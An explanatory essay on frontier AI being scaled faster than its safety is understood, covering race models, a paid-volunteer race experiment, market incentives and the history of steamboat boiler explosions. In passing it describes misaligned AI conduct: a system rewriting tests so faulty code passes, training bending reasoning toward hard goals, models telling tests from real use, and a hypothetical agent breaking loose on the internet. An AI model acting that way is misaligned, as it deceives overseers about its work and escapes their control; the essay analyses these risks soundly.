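# Scaling a new kind of intelligence faster than its safety is understood, and the comparison with earlier technologies

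## What the worry is, and how the appeal to history works

Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. A handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable ones. These systems and the companies that build them are called frontier AI. Each generation is more capable than the last, largely because it gets more data and computing power. Some AI researchers, executives and scholars fear that the companies are making these systems more powerful faster than anyone is learning to make them safe, and that none of the companies can wait without falling behind the others. They often point to older technologies that spread before people understood the dangers, such as steam boilers and leaded petrol. Others, some just as well informed, think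 that the race is necessary, that the danger is exaggerated, or that slowing down would be riskier.

The *substrate* of an intelligence is the medium it runs in, such as living brain tissue for a chess player or a trained network on computer chips for a chatbot. *Scaling* means making a technology larger or more powerful, or spreading its use, mostly by adding more of the same inputs. A company that trains the same sort of network on ten times the text with ten times the chips has scaled it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it once seemed very unlikely that fairly simple algorithms would get better at all kinds of mental tasks just from more computation and data.

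*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. If asked to make a faulty program pass its tests, an aligned system fixes the program, whereas a misaligned one may rewrite the tests. The *safety gap* is the difference between what a technology can do and what its makers know about keeping it safe. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, are a current example. They can work unattended for long stretches, but there is no scientific guarantee that they will follow their instructions, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

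A *race* is a contest in which the reward for coming first is so large that each competitor is tempted to trade safety for speed. A company is in a race if it wants another month of tests but expects a less careful competitor to take its customers in the meantime. A *shared hazard* is a danger that one competitor creates but that threatens all of them, and outsiders too. If one firm's agent got loose on the internet and began breaking into computers, a more careful rival would be as exposed as anyone, and so would a hospital that had bought nothing from either firm.

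### Why a trained network counts as a new substrate

An ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote code for it. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. A neural network has no such code for each thing it does. It is made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces, though nobody programmed it to detect either. Engineers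 choose the general layout, the data and the algorithm, but not what the billions or trillions of weights end up computing.

Developers can often build a stronger system by putting more chips and more data through much the same training process, without understanding how the last system worked. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", and that his company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concepts inside one mid-sized model, and suspected that even a small model holds a billion or more. On those figures, they had mapped at most a few per cent of the model's concepts.

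Amodei's claim that this ignorance is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology seems too strong. People have often scaled things they could not explain. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, and farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. But AI models, unlike wheat, can write software and carry out instructions. Without knowing how a network works inside, people do not know what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

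People can usually guess how a stranger will take a request, because they share an evolutionary history and both grew up among other people. A network's history is quite different, so Pachocki also argues that nobody can assume it will keep to human principles by default or extend them to new situations as a person would. On this argument, good behaviour has to be shown with evidence, but there is no reason given to think the network is hostile.

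Networks learn from a vast amount of human writing, which probably makes human-like conduct more likely in familiar settings. It is weaker evidence about their conduct in unfamiliar settings, and a more capable system will meet more of those. Pachocki partly accepts the argument that networks must absorb a good deal of human morality from this writing. One of the two main families of alignment methods steers a model towards the well-behaved part of what it learned from its original data. But according to Pachocki, when further training pushes the model towards very hard goals, it can learn to bend its decent-sounding reasoning until that reasoning permits whatever reaches the goal. The other family rewards a model for following a written set of principles. This works well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered.

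### Four claims, and what would make each false

The worry combines four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Ability can grow without understanding.
2. Competition stops anyone from waiting.
3. The harm could be severe.
4. It could come too fast, or be too final, to learn from.

The full worry requires all four claims to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gave each a 70 per cent chance and treated them as independent. The chance that all four are true would then be about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). But the claims make one another more likely, since a hard race leaves less time for understanding, so that person's real figure ought to be higher.

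Of the four claims, the claim that ability can outrun understanding has the best evidence and a fairly clear test. It would be false if researchers could predict what a model would do from its training plan, or could reliably find a finished model's faults by examining it. Amodei expects the second to become possible, and in 2025 Anthropic set a goal of detecting most model problems this way by 2027. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using tools that read the network's internals. This is encouraging, though those teams knew there was something to find. The claim would also matter less if ability stopped growing. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress would slow or level off before 2030, for example because of a shortage of data or energy. There was no sign of that by mid-2026. According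 to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

The claim that competition puts companies that wait at a disadvantage, so they wait less than they themselves think wise, is easier to defend than the claim that competition stops anyone from waiting. A single serious competitor that made a real sacrifice by waiting and still kept its place would refute the stronger claim. The same panel reports that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk limits they set themselves, and in 2026 several industry leaders called for a slower pace. Pachocki is candid about the pressure, writing that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves AI because there is no other way to stay at the frontier. But Pachocki stops short of calling a great acceleration of such research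 the right thing for the field to do collectively.

Even the weaker version would fail if being careful did not put a company at a disadvantage, perhaps because customers paid for it or because the same rules bound every competitor. It would also fail if the supposed rival were not racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a contest between the United States and China to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, risks a race to the bottom on safety. But they also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race for it, so some of the pressure may come from what each side believes about the other.

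On severity, Rendall and colleagues have in mind people losing control of their future to machines much cleverer than they are. The United Nations panel adds misuse, such as novices getting help with biotechnology or cyberattacks. The evidence on severity is thinner, and Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) explains why it may stay thin. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe. And anyone who can picture a workable route has good reason not to publish it. These points are fair, but nobody can check the claim without a detailed account of the danger.

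A firm limit on the damage would still count against the worry, for example if people with AI advice kept failing for lack of materials or laboratory skill. So would defences that improved as quickly as the means of attack. Success at alignment would not settle the matter because, as Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm if the wrong person owned it. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, the mathematician John von Neumann made the general point that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever separate them.

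The last claim is that people may not be able to learn AI safety from accidents, as engineers have learned much of what they know about safety. Learning this way takes time, and people have to survive the accidents. If AI systems come to do the work of developing the next AI systems, there may be little time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outdoing people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times faster. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, and those who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect these delays to leave room for correction. Some mistakes may also be irreversible, however fast or slow progress is. As a modest existing example, Bengio and colleagues note that a company cannot recall a model's weights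 after publishing them for anyone to download. The claim would be false if the first accidents were small enough to survive, clear enough to act on, and early enough to leave some years for correction.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when changing it is easy, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes that line and goes through his reasons for it. Other arrangements come to depend on the technology. Competitors put their effort into improving the design that everyone expects to win and stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism. And some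 technologies come in big, expensive units with long lead times and special infrastructure, so mistakes are slow and costly to undo. Frontier AI's data centres, for which developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars, fit that last description well.

Collingridge also noticed that energy planners added supply in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the larger supply, and the growth in demand then seemed to prove the planners right. The same could happen with computing capacity that companies build for fear of falling behind. A race discourages nearly all of the remedy Collingridge proposed, which was to prefer reversible choices by moving in small steps, keeping several options open and favouring designs whose errors show up quickly and do little damage.

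Experience shows that technologies can be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they can't. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, looks back over some forty years and finds the tension real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators did well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollutants whose chemistry they already knew. Civil aviation did well despite poorer knowledge, because its engineers and operators built precaution into equipment, training and routine. Control was less successful when the kind of harm was previously unknown. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were already in wide use when chemists found that they destroy ozone. Control was also difficult where the harm depended on how people responded to a technology,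 or where the technology had no clear boundary. The article lists AI as an example of the latter.

By that classification, frontier AI starts out poorly understood. The prospects for controlling it look better, at least for now, because so few countries and companies hold the means to build it. The United Nations panel reports that 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and that at several steps of the chip supply chain a single supplier has 80 per cent or more of the world market. A government that wanted to act would therefore know where to intervene, though that doesn't mean any government wants to.

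Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed. Collingridge assumed that knowledge would come with time. That assumption is less safe with AI, because developers may replace a model while researchers are still studying it, and some models can tell a test from real use, which makes the tests less informative. The United Nations panel calls the same dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", pointing to monitoring after release and outside assessment, among other measures.

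### What a comparison with the past can show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the simple form of an argument from analogy. If one thing resembles another in certain known respects, and the first has some further feature, then plausibly the second has it too. "Plausibly" means only that there is some reason to take the idea seriously before anyone has tested it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, circle the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too had living creatures. The resemblances were real, but the argument did not explain how moons and rotation would produce life. Without a causal link of that kind in the first case, resemblances to the second give little reason to think it shares the further feature.

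The same goes for technology. Pointing out that leaded petrol and AI both made money and spread widely is the same kind of argument as Reid's. It would be better to trace how the pursuit of profit affected what people learned about lead and when they acted on it, and then look for the same links in AI companies.

A case traced in that way can show that a mechanism is real, such as a race leading competent people to skip precautions they knew about. It can also provide a counterexample, since one group of rivals who stopped in time disproves the idea that nobody ever waits. But no case gives the probability of the outcome this time. People remember certain technologies because they went wrong, and far fewer write histories of the ones that companies hurried to market without much harm, so a collection of disasters is little evidence of how often haste ends in one. Five cases would also be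 a small sample, even if someone had drawn them at random.

The more AI is a new kind of thing, as Pachocki assumes, the less we can learn about it from older technologies, whether that history is used to support the worry or to dismiss it. History is probably most useful for judging whether competition stops people from waiting, because that depends on how companies, governments and scientists behave, and they have changed less than the technology. It is much less useful for judging how severe or sudden harm from AI could be.

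Four questions fit steamboat boilers, leaded petrol, the atomic and hydrogen bombs, nuclear reactors and gene splicing, and they fit frontier AI and computers made of living neurons as well:

- What did people know when scaling began? Ignorance of a danger calls for research, and neglect of a known danger calls for something else.
- What pushed the pace? A rival may have done so, but so may a monopolist's profits, a government's enthusiasm or scientific curiosity.
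- How did the harm show itself? A burst boiler is hard to overlook, while a slow poison can pass for ordinary ill health for decades.
- What closed the safety gap, if anything did? The answer might be better science, a law, a substitute or a decision to stop, and it matters how long that took and who bore the harm in the meantime.

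## Why competitors cut safety: models and an experiment

Suppose that two developers are racing to build the same system and that the winner gets 100. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or careless. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. Skipping precautions saves time, so a careless developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. But a careless winner causes a disaster with probability *p*, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A careful winner never causes one. A developer can then expect the following:

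| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| If careful | 50 | 20 |
| If careless | 80 × (1 − *p*) | 50 × (1 − *p*) |

A developer with a careful rival does better by being careless if 80 × (1 − *p*) is more than 50, so *p* must be below 37.5 per cent. A developer with a careless rival does better by being careless if 50 × (1 − *p*) is more than 20, so *p* must be below 60 per cent. When *p* is below 37.5 per cent, a developer therefore does better by being careless whatever the rival does. If *p* is 20 per cent, both developers are careless and each expects 40, although each would have expected 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

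Between 37.5 and 60 per cent, each developer does best by matching its rival, so two careful developers stay careful and two careless ones stay careless. Above 60 per cent, each developer does better by being careful even if its rival is careless. Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms has a similar pattern, in which the firms race endlessly when the risk is low and do not race when it is high.

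The right remedy depends on *p*. Between 37.5 and 60 per cent, each developer would choose care if it were sure the other would too, so a reliable way to check on each other may be enough. Below 37.5 per cent, checking does not help, because a developer would cut corners even if it knew its rival was careful. Stopping that would take a penalty or a binding rule. The worst outcomes are just under 60 per cent, where two developers who distrust each other can get stuck cutting corners, with a better than even chance of disaster.

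In this game, the developers lose only the prize in a disaster, and nobody else loses anything. If a disaster instead left each developer 100 worse off than at the start, the two thresholds would fall to about 19 and 43 per cent. The upper threshold falls by less because the developers share the hazard. When one developer takes care and its rival doesn't, the rival wins more often, so the chance of disaster falls by only a fifth.

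*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found three similar zones in a longer race, where careless developers work faster but risk a setback to their own work. If they work one and a half times as fast and the prize can be won soon, the zones divide at a 33 and a 78 per cent chance of a setback. Between those figures, developers choose to be careless even though all of them would do better by being careful. Below 33 per cent, carelessness is better even for the developers as a group because the prize comes sooner, so a rule that forced them to be careful would do harm.

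Nobody has measured which of these cases real companies or countries are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks, see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper disputes the payoffs, arguing that supporters of a race may overestimate the prize and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, competitors partly create the dilemma by believing they are in it.

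### Enmity, and what rivals know about each other

Real developers can be more or less careful, and some are better than others at building AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both differences, and later work on AI races often starts from its model. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

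A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. So safety falls as enmity rises and as teams join. It rises with μ, because when ability matters a great deal, a team gains little by skimping. The authors had expected all this. They were surprised that knowledge also raises the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

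| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will rarely win by being careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams being closely matched, because the leader has to cut its own precautions until undercutting them is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader keeps a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

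In 2013, *Racing to the Precipice* described real AI teams as close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with their new AI models, so they know far more about one another. Secrecy is not necessarily safer, though. The same paper points out that it makes trust and agreements harder, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that public knowledge is usually less risky than private knowledge. In the 2023 model, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra recklessness of states that discover they are close. In both models, knowledge is dangerous in a close race.

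An enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption for companies, because it means that one firm's managers would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. The model also assumes a single finish, after which all that matters is whether the winner was careful. If second place has value, the incentive to skimp on safety is weaker.

### When the one behind deploys first

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets competitors wait and learn, which Armstrong and colleagues' model does not. Two states gain knowledge of a risky technology over time, at a pace that depends partly on luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.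 A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely. In the model, a disaster is worse for a state than losing.

A state that is behind deploys early if it dreads losing and its less advanced technology still has a fair chance of working. If such a state catches up, the danger falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is too weak to win even by deploying early, the state that is behind waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. The paper's analogy is a foot race. Runners who are neck and neck have a good chance without cheating, and those far behind give up. The temptation to cheat is greatest for a runner who is a little way back and can win only by cutting a corner.

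Holding a hostile rival back may leave it just close enough to gamble on cutting safety, which complicates the common idea that a race is safe when it has a clear leader. The paper warns against treating this result as advice to widen or narrow any particular gap, and suggests that reducing enmity may do more good. In its model, greater enmity never lowers the minimum risk of disaster.

A partial safety improvement can also make a disaster more likely, because it can persuade people to use something they had considered too dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows this in a case where two states have fairly low enmity. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys while one is behind, and if they draw level they use a safer version. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Research that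 cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall risk of disaster. Further improvements below 16 per cent would reduce it again. These figures come from invented settings, so only their pattern matters.

### How much the number of competitors matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

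In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an interview with the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026): a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with different mathematics, and adds that a worse catastrophe does not deter firms from racing. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a high enough risk makes everyone careful, because a developer can still win by being careful. Where only speed wins, a firm that stays out gives up its chance of the prize and gains little protection.

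Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result would explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and still spend billions on the race. It would also mean that these leaders have a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone. But a firm that thinks the risk is small would spend just as much, so we can't tell from the spending which explanation is right.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much each motive adds. It models the period between an AI that automates the engineering of AI and one that outdoes human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. The rule is close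 to a halt, because it leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for making models more capable, compared with 50 per cent in the race.

Gan measures each motive by how large a cut in danger a lab would demand before accepting one more month of delay. Danger means cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the period. Impatience for the money accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, which adds 0.50 points. The contest to be first adds another 7.5, for a total of about 8.3. Under the common rule, the labs would accept the delay in return for a cut of 0.25 points.

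Gan shows that how much of the extra risk the contest explains depends on which of the two motives is removed first. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the contest explains only 39 per cent. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, and it drops to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 per cent instead of 75.

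The inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest at the value that makes the labs spend half their computing power on research, so the large figure for the contest follows partly from that choice. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces that spending. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates concern a less specific danger and so ought to be lower, but if they are about right for the race, the model's figures deserve little weight.

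In Gan's model, the effect of adding labs depends on whether the total danger at a given pace grows with their number. If it stays the same, each newcomer makes every lab feel less responsible, and they all speed up. The share of computing power used for research rises from 11 per cent with two labs to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with four. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, a newcomer doesn't dilute anyone's responsibility, and the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab can expect. Beyond three labs, the reward for speed starts to fall, and labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into research. The total danger still rose in every case Gan calculated, because there were more labs to cause it.

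The two models also differ on whether one company can lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully. In Gan's calculation, if one lab slows almost to a halt, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

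### An experiment with paid volunteers

These models assume that people calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a race for money. Each player acted as a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the competitor chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the competitor chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

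A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus up to £5 depending on how they did. The main analysis covers 338 of the recruits and 2,888 decisions.

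Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered two main hypotheses. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The second was that people's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

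The researchers added the 10 per cent version after the first results surprised them. People chose Unsafe more often in it, 64 per cent of the time, and the difference is statistically significant. But they played later than the others, and about 70 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those who faced a 60 per cent maximum. Choosing Unsafe also made financial sense at 10 per cent, because two players who always did so could expect slightly more money than two who always chose Safe.

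The finding that the paper is named for came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not planned to test. Such patterns are more likely to be flukes. The strongest pattern was that people followed their competitor. Among people who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the competitor had just played Unsafe. The same pattern is weaker in a regression that the researchers had planned for the hypothesis about risk, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

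The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker, even though the paper's title mentions it. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for what people did in the first round, the p-value is 0.113, which most researchers would treat as no clear result. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to reverse, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

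People can be careless in a race without being unusually greedy or unaware of the danger. The volunteers in this experiment were playing for a couple of pounds and saw their risk on the screen in every round. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the strategies compared was to start with Safe and then copy the competitor, yet more than half of the choices were Unsafe. People whose competitor played Safe were more likely to play Safe themselves, which is mildly encouraging.

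The experiment cannot show how much of the carelessness came from competition, because nobody played without a competitor. Setbacks also hurt only the person who had taken the risk. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect in companies, and it is hard to say whether that effect would be larger or smaller. A company has lawyers, staff who may object and a reputation to protect, and its managers can talk to their rivals. But it also has billions at stake, and much of the harm from its mistakes may fall on other people.

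### How competition can reward safety

The models so far treat safety only as a disadvantage. But customers dislike products that misbehave, and courts can make companies pay for harm, so being careful may also bring in money. In the two-developer game with *p* at 20 per cent, both developers end up careless. This can change if a careless winner loses part of the prize to departing customers or legal bills, even without a disaster. If that loss is more than about 22 of the 100, two careful developers have no reason to become careless. If it is more than 50, the only stable outcome is for both to be careful. A penalty well below the full prize could therefore end the dilemma, provided that someone can tell who was careless.

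*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build competing products on it. Competition generally makes the product companies invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The supplier, which is the role frontier companies play, may invest too little because the other companies keep part of the benefit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to release products too early, but that they may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

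The evidence from the AI market is suggestive at best. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. This shows that some customers reward a company for taking a stand, but not that they would reward it for an extra month of tests. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a broader case in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, citing results from an automated auditing system called Petri. In those results, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially better aligned during 2025, but xAI's did not. Competition did not prevent that progress and may have helped, but better research methods could also explain it.

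Customer pressure works best on faults that customers notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that when two companies both have untrustworthy models and one finds a fix, the other must find one quickly, but it argues that this does not make every developer safe enough. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. When the hazard is shared, the slowest developer to adopt safety measures may matter more than the average one.

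Many harms also fall on people who are not customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made of a real person without consent, which harm the victim rather than the company. They note that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the economics and reports that reputation can bring firms' care closer to the efficient level when buyers know little about a product's safety, but does so less well as more firms compete or their products become more alike. Safety research is also largely an upfront cost, and a firm with a smaller market share has fewer sales over which to recover it.

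Liability does not depend on customers noticing whether a product is safe, but the same review reports that increasing it sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when humanity's survival is at stake. Because only the responsible company pays, liability gives it a reason to hold back that a catastrophe shared by everyone does not. However, no court could collect damages after a catastrophe on that scale, so the company would have to pay beforehand, for instance through premiums for insurance required before release.

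## Steamboat boilers, 1816–1860

American steamboat owners in the 1830s had good reasons of their own to prevent boiler explosions, but boilers went on exploding for decades. An explosion could destroy the boat, kill the crew and drive passengers to other boats. The danger also fell mostly on the boat that took the risk, so it was shared much less widely than a disaster is in the models of AI races.

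The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 elsewhere in the country.

Engineers knew of the danger beforehand. James Watt, whose engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. His patent ran out in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in full in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Historians she quotes argue that Watt could not have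 prevented high-pressure engines by refusing to build them, because many less skilled engineers were willing to take the risk. His campaign did slow their adoption in England. Trevithick complained that competitors were exaggerating the danger, and Watt did sell low-pressure engines, but he was right to expect explosions.

Boats on the western rivers needed engines that were light, cheap and strong enough to push against fast currents. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives early working pressures of 50 to 125 psi, rising to more than 200 by the mid-1850s. Some of this was recklessness, but extra steam was sometimes the safer choice, because a boat that ran short of power in a strong current could hit the rocks.

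### How a boiler failed, and why so often at the dock

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the usual western design. A boat had up to seven boilers side by side, each an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with quarter-inch walls. Hot gas from a fire passed under the cylinder and then through two wide tubes, called flues, that ran through the water inside. Steam collected above the water and went to the engine, where it pushed a piston. The pressure kept the water liquid well above its normal boiling point. If the iron gave way, the pressure dropped and some of that water turned to steam almost at once. According to Bernhardt, a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi held as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

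The water normally covered the flues by only about an inch, compared with about 14 inches in a railway locomotive. If the level fell below the top of a flue, no water cooled the iron there, and it could become red-hot, soften and collapse. Poor iron, corrosion and overloaded safety valves also caused explosions.

Boilers were most likely to run low on water at a landing. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop, because it took time to build up steam again. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the main engine, so it stopped when the boat did, and the water boiled away without being replaced. Passengers also tended to crowd to one side, which tilted the boat and let water run from the higher boilers into the lower ones. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce published British figures showing that 19 of 23 explosions had happened while the vessel was stopping or just as its engines started.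 The remedy was the "doctor", a pump that worked even when the main engine was still, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

Crews knew from experience that low water and explosions were linked, but they were wrong about why. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought water thrown into very hot steam flashed into more steam and burst the boiler, or that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, and a few blamed electricity.

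### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* as the boat left Memphis, killing between 40 and 60 people. Later that year the Treasury agreed to fund experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science. The first plan was for about $1,500 of work. Historians generally regard the Treasury's funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

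Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache tested the theories about boiler explosions one at a time. They built a large iron boiler and a smaller one with glass walls, which let them compare the true water level with the gauge reading. They found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen in a boiler. When they injected water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. In a quarry outside the city, they raised the pressure in test boilers slowly until the boilers burst, which showed that an explosion did not need a sudden jump in pressure. A second team, under Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

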